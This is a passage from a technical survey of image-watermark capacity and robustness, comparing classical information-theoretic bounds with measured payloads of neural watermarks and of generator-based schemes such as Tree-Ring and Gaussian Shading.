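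The capacity formula also depends on the limits applying to every image. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that if they apply only on average, the capacity is zero at any attack strength. For example, an attacker with an average budget of 650 can turn about a quarter of the images into grey rectangles and leave the rest untouched. Every message in that quarter is lost, however short the message or strong the code. Tests that report an average PSNR over many attacked images therefore describe a much looser restriction than the one in the capacity formula.

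The two theories also differ in the information available to the detector. Moulin and O'Sullivan assume that it includes the attack channel, a situation that Topak, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues (2005) call uncommon in practice. Cohen and Lapidoth drop this assumption and show that doing so does not change the capacity in their game. Their upper limit does, however, depend on the attacker's knowledge of the embedder.

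### Real pictures hold less

Cohen and Lapidoth prove that, under mild technical conditions, a host with independent, normally distributed samples has the largest capacity of all hosts with the same variance, because the embedder hides the message in the host's unpredictability.

Their counterexample is a host whose samples take only two values, like a scanned page of black text. If every pixel is exactly 50 levels above or below mid-grey, and the attacker rounds each pixel back to the nearer of the two values, the embedder can send information only by pushing pixels across the middle. A 42 dB distortion limit allows this in about one pixel in 600, so the payload is at most about 4,600 bits. For a normally distributed host with the same variance, and an attacker with the same distortion limit as the embedder, the formula gives about 131,000 bits.

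Photographs lie between the two. The usual approach is to split the image into frequency bands or wavelet coefficients, treat each as a normal source with its own variance, and let the embedder and the attacker each choose how to distribute their allowed distortion. Moulin and Mihçak (2002), in *A framework for evaluating the data-hiding capacity of image sources*, did this with several statistical models of images.

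In the simplest version, a fraction of the coefficients are strong, such as those along edges and in texture, and the rest are close to zero. The weak coefficients add no capacity because an attacker can erase them with little distortion, so the zero-capacity threshold applies to them. The capacity is then roughly the formula's value times the fraction of strong coefficients. If that fraction were a tenth, the 12,000 bits at 30 dB would become about 1,200.

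Capacity estimates depend heavily on the statistical model of the image. Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2006), in *The Edge Process Model and Its Application to Information-Hiding Capacity Analysis*, describe edges more accurately than earlier models did. They therefore find less randomness in a photograph, and their capacity estimates are significantly lower.

They accept that a still better model would lower the limit again, which undermines the idea of a fixed limit for a given photograph. In the 2003 paper they had already considered a designer who marks many images under one model of what images look like, and an attacker who later gets a better model. By then the images have been released, so the designer can at best improve the detector.

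### Five assumptions

The formulas depend on five conditions about how the attack works, what the attacker knows and who runs the system. In *We Can Hide More Bits* (2025), Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues criticise most of this theory as convenient mathematics detached from reality, objecting mainly to the first two conditions.

1. The attacker has a limit on squared error. Both budgets use the same pixel-by-pixel measure, and the zero-capacity threshold exists only in terms of it. This suits compression and added noise fairly well. It fits badly when an edit redraws detail that viewers don't track. In the example, an image below about 14 dB counts as destroyed even if nobody can see what is wrong with it.

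2. The attack acts sample by sample, and the detector knows which sample is which. Costa's noise has this form. Cohen and Lapidoth allow any change within the budget, but the budget itself rules out most movement. If the samples of a host are independent, shifting all of them by one place causes a mean squared change of twice the variance, about 5,000 in the example, which is well beyond the point where the capacity is zero. Yet the shift leaves the mark almost intact, only out of place. In real photographs neighbouring pixels are alike, so a small shift costs less, but crops and rotations still tend to exceed the budget. Petrov and colleagues point out that the classical results cover only small changes, apart from a 2005 paper by Merhav that allows large rearrangements of the pixels.

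3. The attacker lacks the key. Cohen and Lapidoth place no limit on the key's length, and in their game the attacker sees only one marked image. What the key is worth shows in a guarantee that Chen and Wornell prove for QIM, which holds even against an attacker who knows everything. The detector is never wrong if the attack moves the image by less than half the distance between grids. For a single bit spread over the whole 512 by 512 image at 42 dB, that guarantee runs out at a change of about 1.75 levels per pixel, or 43 dB. The attack is then less visible than the mark. Against an attacker without the key, the same image could carry hundreds of bits at 20 dB. The attacker must not know the host either.

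4. The attacker has no access to the detector. In the game the attacker knows how the detector works but cannot run it, since running it takes the key. The attacker produces one forgery and never learns whether it succeeded. A public checking service breaks this condition, and the capacity formulas put no price on its answers.

5. One designer controls one embedder and one detector. The two share their codewords and key, and the designer fixes both before any attack. If a second company adds its own mark at 42 dB, the formula counts that mark as mild noise with D₂ equal to D₁, which by itself would leave room for about 131,000 bits. Interference between marks is therefore a minor problem in this theory. But the theory has no place for a detector that doesn't know whose mark to look for, or for a company that will not share its key with the others.

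## Compression, crops and rotation: the formulas against measurements

Costa's formula predicts that an image watermark can carry thousands of bits through moderate compression, but the post-hoc watermarks in use carry a few hundred at most. Either the formula omits something that reduces capacity, or current systems use only a small part of it. Compression, crops and rotation help decide between these explanations because researchers have measured their effects on many systems, and because the formula's assumptions fit compression much better than crops and rotation, which move the pixels.

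### Counting marked images

Petrov and colleagues estimate the payload ceiling by counting the marked images that a quality limit allows. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 196,608 dimensions. Requiring a PSNR of at least 42 dB keeps the marked image within a fixed distance of the host, inside a ball around it. If an embedder assigns a different message to each of the possible images in this ball, its payload in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number.

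For a ball this large, the number of images nearly equals the volume, and the logarithm of that number is about ½ log₂(2πe × D₁) bits for each of the 196,608 numbers. D₁ is the mean squared change, which is 4.1 at 42 dB. For a plain grey host, this gives 3.06 bits per number, or about 602,000 bits for the image. If the host's pixels are all fully black or fully white, each number can change in only one direction. This removes at most one bit per number, which leaves at least about 400,000 bits.

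Edits reduce the count by making different images identical. When software rotates an image, or crops it and enlarges the rest to the original size, each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, rounded to a whole level. This squeezes the ball in some directions, stretches it in others and flattens it in a few. Two marked images that differed only along a squeezed direction may become identical after rounding, and the detector can then no longer tell their messages apart. Stretching doesn't compensate, because it creates no new images.

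Petrov and colleagues therefore estimate the remaining capacity by multiplying the count by every squeezing factor below one and leaving out the flattened directions. At 40 dB, the estimate is nearly 100,000 bits after the harshest crop they tested. Because this estimate may be too high or too low, they also prove a much more conservative lower bound. They find a maximum for the number of marked images an edit can merge into one, then divide the total count by that maximum. At 42 dB, the guaranteed payload is at least 26,273 bits under the strongest compression they tested, 14,676 bits after a rotation of 30 degrees, and 904 bits after the harshest crop.

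Even 904 bits is more than present systems carry, but the figure is less certain than it looks. The calculation is feasible only for very small images, so Petrov and colleagues ran it at 16 by 16 pixels, where the guarantee was between three and four bits, and scaled the result up by area. They also used a plain grey host image. With photographs, a blind detector could confuse a marked version of one picture with a marked version of another. Petrov and colleagues estimate that avoiding this reduces capacity by at most 10,240 bits for an image of this size. That is small compared with 100,000 bits but much larger than 904, so for photographs only the working estimate supports any capacity under the harshest crop.

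Each bound also covers a single edit that the designer knows in advance. A real mark has to survive any edit from a long list, and often several in a row. The bounds don't cover combined edits, regeneration, adversarial removal or measures of visible quality other than PSNR.

The bounds also leave out noise. They count two images that differ by one level at one pixel as able to carry different messages, as long as the images still differ after the edit. Their compression is a simplified JPEG that halves the resolution of the colour information and discards the finest frequencies, but does not round the frequency coefficients it keeps. Real JPEG rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size. The smallest step in the example table that Petrov and colleagues reproduce is 10 levels. Rounding at that step typically shifts a coefficient by about 2.9 levels, while a 42 dB mark spread evenly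 over the image shifts it by about 2.

Costa's formula does include noise. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, found that JPEG compression at quality 50 gives 256 by 256 pixel photographs a PSNR of about 31 dB. For noise of that strength, the formula gives roughly 10,000 bits, or roughly 1,000 if only a tenth of the coefficients can hide a mark, as in the earlier example. The true limit under everyday compression is therefore probably much closer to current payloads than the count of 602,000 is.

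### A grey square and a larger network

To find out why trained systems fall so far short of their bounds, Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal, Meta's open 256-bit watermark. They made the task as easy as they could by hiding messages in a single solid grey image, applying no edits and limiting only the squared error. Video Seal learned to carry 512 bits without errors. At 1,024 bits, it read only 89.6% of the bits correctly, at a PSNR of 40 dB.

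They then replaced the embedder and the detector with one linear layer each, about the simplest trainable component. This version carried 1,024 bits at 44 dB and 2,048 bits at 40 dB without errors, after a twelfth as many rounds of training. A hand-designed rule shifts each of the 196,608 numbers by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 levels, so each holds log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits. It carries 456,509 bits at 42 dB, about three quarters of the theoretical count.

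Video Seal also made little use of extra pixels. When it was trained on a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, it again carried 512 bits, at almost 42 dB. An image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 64 such tiles, which together would carry 32,768 bits.

These experiments show that the network stores bits inefficiently in a blank image that nobody edits. They are weaker evidence of how close it comes to the limit with photographs and edits, since the linear layers and the hand-made rule would fail with either. A system can leave capacity unused in the easy task and still be close to the limit in the hard one.

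Petrov and colleagues also tested this by building Chunky Seal, which carries 1,024 bits. It has the same basic design as Video Seal, but its embedder is about 90 times larger, its detector is 23 times larger, and it marks all three colour channels instead of brightness alone. On SA-1B, a collection of large photographs, Chunky Seal's PSNR was 45.3 dB, compared with 44.4 dB for Video Seal. Averaged over a range of mild edits, it read 99.15% of bits correctly, compared with 99.31% for Video Seal. Chunky Seal did worse on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, at 0.0085 against 0.0019.

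The result shows that 256 bits was not the limit for this kind of watermark, but it depends on the pictures. On COCO, a collection of smaller photographs, JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered Chunky Seal's accuracy to 72%, while Video Seal's was still 99%. The size of the photographs is a likely reason. Both models work at 256 by 256 pixels, so a mark enlarged to fit a big photograph has coarser detail, which JPEG preserves better.

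### Neural marks as noisy channels

Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* that the shortfall comes from how these systems are built and trained, and that it can be reduced without a larger network. They studied Video Seal and its successor Pixel Seal, which each carry 256 bits, and Adobe's TrustMark, which carries 100. In all three, the detector computes one number per bit from the image and reads the bit from the number's sign.

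Gesny and Giboulot marked 10,000 photographs with random messages and found that these numbers roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on ρ when the bit is 1 and on −ρ when it is 0. Each bit therefore behaves as if it had passed through its own channel with Gaussian noise. The ratio ρ/σ corresponds to the d′ per bit in spread spectrum, and the chance of misreading a bit is Φ(−ρ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

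The capacity of such a channel, in message bits per transmitted bit, is

C = 1 − h₂(Φ(−ρ/σ)), with h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The function h₂ is 0 when the detector never errs and 1 when it is guessing. (The paper's first statement of the formula lacks the "1 −", but its calculations include it.) Capacity is more informative than the bit accuracy that developers usually report. A detector that reads 99.7% of bits correctly still gets at least one bit wrong in more than half of all 256-bit messages. It therefore needs an error-correcting code, and capacity accounts for the extra bits that code requires.

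In the table, each cell gives the measured ratio ρ/σ, then the predicted capacity and the measured capacity.

| Edit | Pixel Seal | Video Seal | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.07: 0.99 / 0.96 | 2.03: 0.85 / 0.85 | 3.11: 0.99 / 0.98 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 2.21: 0.90 / 0.88 | 1.64: 0.71 / 0.75 | 2.67: 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Contrast doubled | 1.60: 0.69 / 0.72 | 1.03: 0.38 / 0.47 | 1.26: 0.52 / 0.58 |
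| Crop to 0.6 | 1.73: 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.71: 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.26: 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Rotation by 90° | 1.97: 0.84 / 0.79 | 1.17: 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.20: 0.02 / 0.00 |

Most predictions are within 0.05 of the measurement. The largest errors are for doubled contrast, where the model underestimates all three systems. Doubling the contrast turns many pixels fully black or white, and how many varies greatly between pictures, so a single bell curve is probably a poor fit. For rotation, Video Seal's listed ratio of 1.17 gives a capacity of 0.47 under the formula, not the printed 0.74, which would need a ratio of about 1.7. Since the measured value is 0.75, the ratio is probably a misprint.

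So a channel with Gaussian noise, the basic model of classical theory, describes neural watermarks well, even after crops and rotations that the classical derivation excludes. The detector network has converted the movement of pixels into something like ordinary noise at its output. In Costa's formula, the two distortion budgets determine how much a mark can carry, but in this model a researcher has to measure ρ/σ by running the edit on thousands of images before the formula gives a payload. The model therefore cannot predict how much damage an edit will do.

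By the same formula, Video Seal's 1,024-bit version, with 89.6% of bits correct on the grey square, has a capacity of about 530 bits, hardly more than the 512 Video Seal could already carry. After JPEG at quality 50 on the large SA-1B photographs, Chunky Seal keeps a capacity of about 900 bits and Video Seal about 250. On the smaller COCO photographs the order reverses, with about 155 bits for Chunky Seal and 230 for Video Seal, so Chunky Seal's larger payload is an advantage only when the noise is mild enough.

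### Unused directions

Gesny and Giboulot give two reasons for the low payload of current systems. First, each transmitted number has only two target values, so it can carry at most one bit, however little noise there is. Second, the detector computes many more internal numbers than it uses. In Pixel Seal, it produces 768 and then reduces them to 256. An analysis of how these internal numbers vary showed as many strong independent components as transmitted bits, a few weak ones, and no variation in the remaining directions.

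At Pixel Seal's ratio of 3.07, a channel that allowed graded values instead of two could carry ½ log₂(1 + 3.07²), or 1.7 bits per number. Using all 768 directions would triple the number of channels. Together, these changes would raise the payload at most about fivefold, to some 1,300 bits, if every channel kept the same ratio. That would account for most of the gap if the ceiling under everyday compression is near 1,000 bits, but very little of it if the ceiling is near 100,000.

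Their own system, Secure Neural Watermarking (SNW), makes the second change. It keeps Pixel Seal's network design and training edits but drops the final reduction to 256 numbers. Its training encourages the marks to use all 768 directions equally. It also adds a secret key, which the other three lack. In the tests it still used two values per number. Gesny and Giboulot state a maximum capacity of 656 bits, although their results show about 685 on unedited photographs. The next table gives the total capacity in bits, averaged over 1,000 photographs, with every system set to a PSNR of 48 dB.

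| Edit | Pixel Seal | Video Seal | TrustMark | SNW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 225 | 61 | 686 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 224 | 209 | 49 | 643 |
| Contrast doubled | 182 | 138 | 31 | 395 |
| Rotation by 90° | 221 | 210 | 1 | 487 |
| Crop to 80% | 228 | 163 | 54 | 557 |
| Crop to 60% | 193 | 34 | 1 | 270 |
| Crop to 50% | 144 | 5 | 1 | 102 |

SNW's lead over Pixel Seal is nearly threefold on clean images and shrinks as the edits get harsher, until Pixel Seal wins at the 50% crop. The classical formulas predict this, because under strong noise only the mark's total energy matters, and dividing it among 768 channels instead of 256 no longer helps. Extra channels therefore help most against the edits that every system survives anyway. SNW also changed the images slightly more visibly, with an LPIPS score of 0.0047 against Pixel Seal's 0.0034.

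### Why a one-pixel shift matters

A correlation detector fails when its copy of the pattern no longer lines up with the image. If the pattern is random at every pixel, cropping a single column from the left edge is enough to cause this, because the detector then compares each pixel with the pattern value for its neighbour. In the 512 by 512 example, the crop reduces d′ from 19 to 0, although more than 99% of the mark remains.

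A coarser pattern tolerates larger shifts. If the pattern keeps the same sign across blocks 8 pixels wide, a shift of one pixel preserves seven eighths of the score, and only a shift of 8 pixels removes all of it. But rotating a 512 by 512 picture by one degree moves its corners by about 6 pixels, so even these blocks are mostly misaligned there. Coarse patterns also have more host interference and are easier to see.

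A detector that doesn't know how an image was shifted, rotated or scaled can try every alignment. With 262,144 possible shifts, about 2,000 angles and 400 sizes, that makes roughly 2 × 10¹¹ attempts, each of which could produce a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm probability at one in a billion, the detector must raise its threshold from 6 standard deviations to about 9.3. A mark with a d′ of 19 is still easily detected, so not knowing the alignment reduces detectability surprisingly little. This fits the finding of Petrov and colleagues that a known rotation leaves room for at least 14,000 bits. However, the capacity formulas don't account for computation, and the search requires too much of it for a service that checks a million pictures a day.

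One way classical designers tried to avoid the search was to add a second, easily found pattern that shows how the picture has moved, so that the detector can undo the movement first. This synchronisation pattern uses part of the distortion budget and is an obvious target for an adversary.

Another was to put the mark in properties that don't change when the picture moves. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves, and a shift changes the position of each wave but not its strength. The Fourier–Mellin transform extends this to rotation and resizing. It lays out the wave strengths on a grid of angle against logarithm of frequency, where rotating or resizing the picture becomes a shift. It then takes a second Fourier transform and again keeps only the strengths, which the shift doesn't change. A mark in the resulting numbers can be read without realigning the picture. But each of these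 numbers depends on the whole picture, so cutting off the edges changes them all. Gesny and Giboulot use this example to illustrate a long-standing problem of classical watermarking, that a scheme built to resist rotation, resizing and shifts gives up its resistance to crops.

### Training on edits

In 2018 a system called HiDDeN introduced the method that most post-hoc watermarks now follow. It trains an embedder and a detector together and applies a random edit to the marked image between the two. Training adjusts both networks to reduce reading errors after the edit, so the designer doesn't have to specify how the detector should locate the watermark in the edited image. According to Gesny and Giboulot, Video Seal showed that a system can resist both resizing and cropping if its training includes both.

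In the table of capacities, Pixel Seal keeps 221 of its 240 bits after a quarter turn and 193 after a crop to 60%, a combination that Fourier–Mellin marks could not offer. Neural schemes improve on classical ones mostly against geometric edits. Gesny and Giboulot judge that classical schemes seem to do as well as neural ones against compression, filtering and other edits to pixel values, and are much harder to attack.

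The improvement extends only to some edits. TrustMark loses almost everything after a 90-degree rotation. In tests by Petrov and colleagues on SA-1B, Video Seal read 98% of its bits correctly after a 10-degree rotation but 51% after 30 degrees, about what guessing would give. Chunky Seal and the five other marks they tested did no better than 55% at 30 degrees. The message is still recoverable in principle, since a detector given the angle could rotate the picture back, so the failure comes from what the networks learned.

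Crops show the same gap between systems' actual and possible performance. At a crop setting of 55%, much harsher than the settings in the headline comparison, Video Seal did no better than chance, while Chunky Seal still decoded 87% of its bits correctly. That is enough for a message of about 450 bits with ideal error correction. Chunky Seal's much larger network and extra colour channels outweighed the effect of its fourfold longer payload, which would normally be expected to make a mark more fragile.

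Training the embedder on an edit requires calculating how a small change in the marked image would alter the reading errors, and this calculation has to pass through the edit. Crops and rotations allow this because each output pixel is a weighted average of input pixels. JPEG's rounding causes trouble because a small change in a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value the same and occasionally makes it jump. Designers therefore train with a smooth imitation of JPEG, and MBRS alternates between the imitation and real JPEG. Another option is to stop adjusting the embedder and train only the detector, which can then learn from any edit. Video Seal added such a stage after joint training and reported better accuracy on compressed video.

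### What gives way as the payload grows

Bistroń and Piotrowski tested whether a large payload by itself makes a watermark fragile. They divided 256 by 256 pixel images into square blocks and stored one bit in each block. Blocks 32, 16, 8 and 2 pixels across gave payloads of 64, 256, 1,024 and 16,384 bits. All four versions used the same network design and the same training, which included no edits, and their PSNR ranged from 39.5 dB to 36.1 dB. These systems are weaker than Pixel Seal or SynthID, but their simple design makes the cause of each failure easier to see.

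Across 31 edits, there was practically no relation between how much an edit changed the pixels and how many bits it destroyed. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area both left a PSNR of about 12 dB. With the 64-bit payload, the detector misread 0.01% of bits after the brightness change and 49% after the crop. Blanking out a fifth of the picture caused errors in about a tenth of the bits, as expected if the detector guesses the missing fifth and reads the rest correctly.

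After rotation by 10 degrees, the error rate rose as blocks got smaller, from 22% with blocks of 32 pixels to 44% with 16, 49% with 8 and 50% with 2. Simple geometry gives nearly the same figures. If a block is lost once it has moved by more than half its width, and the detector guesses every lost block, the error rates should be 30%, 45%, 49% and 50%. A larger payload makes the watermark more vulnerable to rotation because more bits need smaller blocks, which tolerate less movement.

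To separate the effects of block size and payload, Bistroń and Piotrowski stored four bits in each 8-pixel block as shades of grey, which raised the payload from 1,024 to 4,096 bits. The error rate after the rotation rose only from 49.1% to 49.8%. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence, because both detectors were close to guessing and could hardly do worse. The agreement with the geometry of moving blocks is more convincing.

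Bistroń and Piotrowski kept the embedder fixed and retrained the 64-bit detector on rotations of up to 10 degrees, among other movements, but the error rate after a 10-degree rotation only fell from 22.1% to 21.8%. Two differences may explain why Video Seal and Pixel Seal succeeded. Their developers also trained the embedder on the edits, and their detectors combine evidence from the whole picture for every bit, so no bit depends on a single block.

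Retraining on compression gave an even worse result. The original detector misread 29% of bits after JPEG compression at quality 75, while one retrained on real JPEG images misread 40%. A detector retrained on compressed video did worse than the original at the same settings it was trained on. By contrast, retraining on colour changes and blur reduced the error rate under salt-and-pepper noise from 40% to 8%, even though the training included no such noise.

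Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that the embedder has to learn about compression, because a detector cannot recover information that is missing from its input. The conclusion is well supported, since systems with jointly trained embedders survive much harsher JPEG compression. But the explanation is not entirely right, because the untrained detector read more bits than the retrained one from the same images. At least some of the information was still there, and retraining made the detector worse at using it. A better training method might recover part of the loss even with a fixed embedder.

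In plain spread spectrum, a designer can always make the mark stronger to gain robustness and accept a lower PSNR. Bistroń and Piotrowski also scaled their embedder's changes by factors between 0.5 and 2 and measured errors on unedited images. Errors rose when the mark was either weaker or stronger than in training. With 64 bits, factors from 1 to 1.5 kept the error rate at or below one in a thousand. With 256 and 1,024 bits the upper limit was 1.25, and with 16,384 bits only the original strength met that error rate.

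They attribute the upper limit partly to pixels that reach the end of the brightness scale, where the mark cannot grow further. Where the mark can be strengthened, doing so helps only modestly. At 64 bits, strengthening it by a factor of 1.5 lowered the PSNR by 3.5 dB and reduced the errors after JPEG at quality 75 from 29% to 25%. The classical trade-off between strength and robustness therefore still holds, but without further training a neural detector may benefit from it only over a small range of strengths.

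Bistroń and Piotrowski propose a narrower trade-off than the usual one, between high payload, which comes from giving each bit its own place, and resistance to movement, which comes from not depending on place. Seed-based marks fit this description. Tree-Ring's concentric rings look the same after a rotation but show only whether the mark is present, while marks that assign bits to positions in the starting noise fail when someone rotates the picture. But Bistroń and Piotrowski go too far in claiming that no scheme has both properties. SNW keeps 487 bits after a quarter turn and 270 after a crop to 60%, because each of its 768 numbers depends on the whole picture. No neural watermark has yet combined a payload of thousands of bits with resistance to movement.

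## When two different images count as the same picture

Classical theory limits how much an attacker can change an image, measured in squared error. Crops and rotations exceed that limit while leaving the picture recognisable, and squared error is an even poorer measure of the changes generative models make. Suppose a program regenerates a photograph of a woman under a tree. The woman, the tree and the light stay as they were, but every hair and every leaf is new. The two images differ a great deal pixel by pixel, yet most viewers would call them the same picture. How much of a watermark can survive such a change depends on how one measures the change.

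### Redrawn leaves in decibels

The 512 by 512 image from the earlier examples has pixel values with a variance of 2,500. Suppose fine detail such as leaves contributes 500 of this, the layout contributes the rest, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95. Five changes to the picture then score as follows.

| Change | MSE | PSNR | A viewer's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shift | 250 | 24 dB | Same picture |
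| Leaves blurred away | 500 | 21 dB | Same picture, spoiled |
| Leaves redrawn | 1,000 | 18 dB | Same picture |
| Flat grey rectangle | 2,500 | 14 dB | No picture |
| New picture from the same prompt | 5,000 | 11 dB | Another picture, equally good |

Blurring the leaves away produces a squared error equal to their variance. Redrawing them produces twice that, because the old leaves and the new ones both contribute to the difference. By squared error, the blurred tree therefore scores 3 dB better than the redrawn one, and a grey rectangle scores 3 dB better than a second good picture of the same subject. The one-pixel shift produces about the same error as random noise of 16 levels on every pixel. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, also criticise pixel distances because they can be large after mild geometric changes that a viewer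 barely notices.

Against the worst attack at 18 dB, the classical formula still gives a 42 dB mark a capacity of about 470 bits, assuming that all samples of the host are equally strong. In the photograph, all of the regeneration's distortion falls on fine detail, so it erases anything the mark stored there and leaves the layout untouched.

### Three measures and their thresholds

Capacity falls to zero when the attacker's distortion limit allows an output that does not depend on the message. Under squared error, that output is a plain grey rectangle, with a PSNR of about 14 dB.

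LPIPS, the learned measure of visible difference, passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses at matching positions. It penalizes changes in exact pixel values less than PSNR does, so an attacker who redraws leaves adds less measured distortion. The squared-error formulas don't carry over to LPIPS, but a mark that exists only in the texture clearly has no capacity once the distortion limit lets the attacker replace all the texture, even if the picture is still far from a grey rectangle. The choice of measure matters for the embedder too, since Chunky Seal did better than Video Seal by PSNR and worse by LPIPS.

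A semantic measure compares only content. The CLIP score, for example, rates how well an image matches a text. By such a measure, any good picture of a woman under a tree is about as close to the original as any other. The attacker can replace the marked image with a fresh one, so the capacity is zero for every mark. The embedder can also choose any suitable picture instead of staying within 2 grey levels of a host.

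Jeon, Lee and Lim (2026) prove a version of this for seed-based marks in *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*. Their attacker must return a valid ordinary output with the same content, which rules out grey rectangles. If the attacker's distortion budget is at least the average distance between two independent outputs with that content, the capacity is zero, because the attacker can replace the marked image with a new, independent output. In some cases, a smaller budget may also reduce the capacity to zero.

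In squared error, this distance is twice the variance that remains once the content is fixed. If "content" includes the layout, only the fine detail can vary, and the threshold in the example is 18 dB. If "content" means only the prompt, nearly everything can vary, and the threshold is about 11 dB. The right definition depends on what the person using the picture needs to keep, so it can't be derived mathematically.

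### Tree-Ring

A mark in an image's layout would survive the redrawing of leaves. A post-hoc embedder can hardly put one there, because moving a branch in a finished photograph is a visible edit. A generator can add the mark while it makes the image, before the branch has a fixed position. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) does this, and its mark appears as small differences in layout that nobody can tell from ordinary variation.

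They mainly used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that starts a 512 by 512 picture from 16,384 random numbers, arranged in four layers of 64 by 64 and drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The embedder computes the Fourier transform of this noise and overwrites the lowest frequencies, inside a small circle, with concentric rings. Each ring has a single value, drawn from a normal distribution because the Fourier transform of ordinary starting noise is also normally distributed. The embedder then transforms the result back, and the generator makes a picture from it as usual.

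The detector converts the picture to the generator's 64 by 64 form and estimates the starting noise by running the denoising backwards, with an empty prompt because the original is unknown. It then takes the Fourier transform of this noise, adds up the squared differences between the values in the circle and the key pattern, and divides by the variance inside the circle. For an unmarked picture, the result follows a known distribution, so the detector can compute a *p-value*, the probability that an unmarked picture would come at least this close to the key. The threshold on the p-value is the false-alarm probability if the noise recovered from ordinary photographs is Gaussian, and Wen and colleagues found that it nearly is.

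Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves a ring unchanged. Wen and colleagues were surprised to find that this also holds for the noise recovered from a rotated picture, even though the generator sits between the noise and the picture. They scored detection by the probability that a marked picture looks more marked than an unmarked one, so 0.5 means guessing. After a 75-degree rotation, a key without rings scored 0.49 and the ringed key scored 0.94. Averaged over unedited pictures and six strong edits, the ringed version found 69% of marks at a false-alarm probability of 1%. RivaGAN, the best of the three post-hoc methods compared, found 45%.

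The rings make the starting noise slightly unusual, which affects the generated pictures as a group. Researchers measure this effect with FID, a distance between a collection of generated pictures and a collection of real ones, where lower is better. Stable Diffusion scored 25.29 without the mark and 25.93 with the rings. A circle filled with zeros withstood rotation best but raised the score to 26.56. A larger circle also made the mark more robust and the pictures worse, so the classical trade-off between robustness and visibility still appears when pictures are compared as collections.

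Because every marked picture deviates in the same way, someone can also detect the mark by comparing averages over many marked and unmarked pictures, according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024). Tree-Ring supports few keys that a detector can tell apart, which limits its use for tracing users.

### Gaussian Shading

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, removed the deviation and raised the payload to 256 bits. Their embedder works in four steps.

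1. It copies the 256-bit message until there is one bit for each of the 16,384 starting numbers, which makes 64 copies.
2. It encrypts the copies with a stream cipher, which combines them with a key-dependent sequence of random-looking bits. The result looks like fair coin flips, although the message repeats.
3. Each encrypted bit decides the sign of one starting number. For the size, the embedder draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes z = Φ⁻¹((u + b)/2), where b is the bit and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With u = 0.3, a 1 gives z = 0.39 and a 0 gives z = −1.04.
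4. The generator makes a picture from these numbers as usual.

Choosing each sign with a fair coin and then drawing a random value from that half of the bell curve produces exactly the normal distribution the generator needs. To read the message, the detector estimates the starting noise, takes the signs, decrypts them and finds the majority value among the 64 copies of each bit. If it gets 30% of the signs wrong at random, fewer than one message bit in a thousand comes out wrong, and at 40%, about 5% do. This is the same trade-off between payload and robustness as in spread spectrum, with copies of a bit in place of pixels. A 64-bit message would have 256 copies of each bit and survive more damage.

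Yang and colleagues also prove that the mark is undetectable without the key. If a program could tell marked pictures from ordinary ones, someone could feed the cipher's output through the same sampling and generation steps, run the program on the result, and so tell that output from true random bits. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible for the cipher used, so no such program should exist.

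The proof requires a new key for every picture. With the same key and message, every picture would start from the same 16,384 signs, and the pictures would vary much less. A provider would therefore have to store billions of keys and find the right one for each suspect picture. Gunn and colleagues solved this with a code whose output looks random each time, even with the same key. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Shading++*, found that the code's robustness fell sharply when the detector did not know how strictly the generator was set to follow the prompt, which users often control.

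Their own design splits the starting noise into two halves. One half uses Gunn and colleagues' code to carry a fresh random seed, and the other carries repeated copies of the message, scrambled with that seed. They treat everything between the starting noise and the detector's estimate of it as a channel that adds Gaussian noise, and they weight each copy by how reliable it looks instead of giving every copy an equal vote. The classical noise model therefore describes these watermarks too, with the noise coming from the generator and its approximate inversion.

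### Imperceptible without an original

For marks of this kind, "imperceptible" means that marked pictures follow the generator's ordinary distribution. Even a million marked pictures give a viewer no evidence of a mark, because an unmarked generator would produce such pictures just as often. This does not guarantee that the mark survives after the picture is generated.

The distortion budget for the embedder is then zero, yet the payload is not, because the embedder can choose among pictures that the generator might have made anyway. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, calculate how much that choice is worth. Suppose the generator produces output x with probability Q(x), the mark carries one of m messages, and the false-alarm probability must stay below α for any source of unmarked data. If the mark leaves the distribution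 unchanged, the lowest possible probability of missing or misreading it is

the sum over all x of max(Q(x) − α/m, 0).

The allowance for false alarms has to cover all m messages, so each gets α/m. If the prompt leaves N equally likely outputs, the sum is 1 − αN/m when N is less than m/α, and zero otherwise. Error-free reading therefore requires

log₂ N ≥ log₂ m + log₂(1/α).

The randomness left in an image once the prompt is fixed, measured in bits, must be at least the size of the payload plus the bits needed to avoid false alarms. A 256-bit payload with a false-alarm probability of one in a million needs about 276 bits. Most prompts for photographs probably leave far more than that, while a prompt for a plain red square leaves almost none. He and colleagues consider no attacks, so this limits what a watermark can carry before anyone edits the picture.

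Jeon and colleagues show that only variation in the starting noise that changes the visible output can carry a message. In their simplest Gaussian model, if this variation is four times as strong as the noise the generator adds, each number can carry at most ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits. A watermark that preserves the distribution exactly also can't carry a payload longer than its secret key. Gaussian Shading can use a short key because its guarantee holds only against observers with limited computing power.

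### "Watermarks in the Sand"

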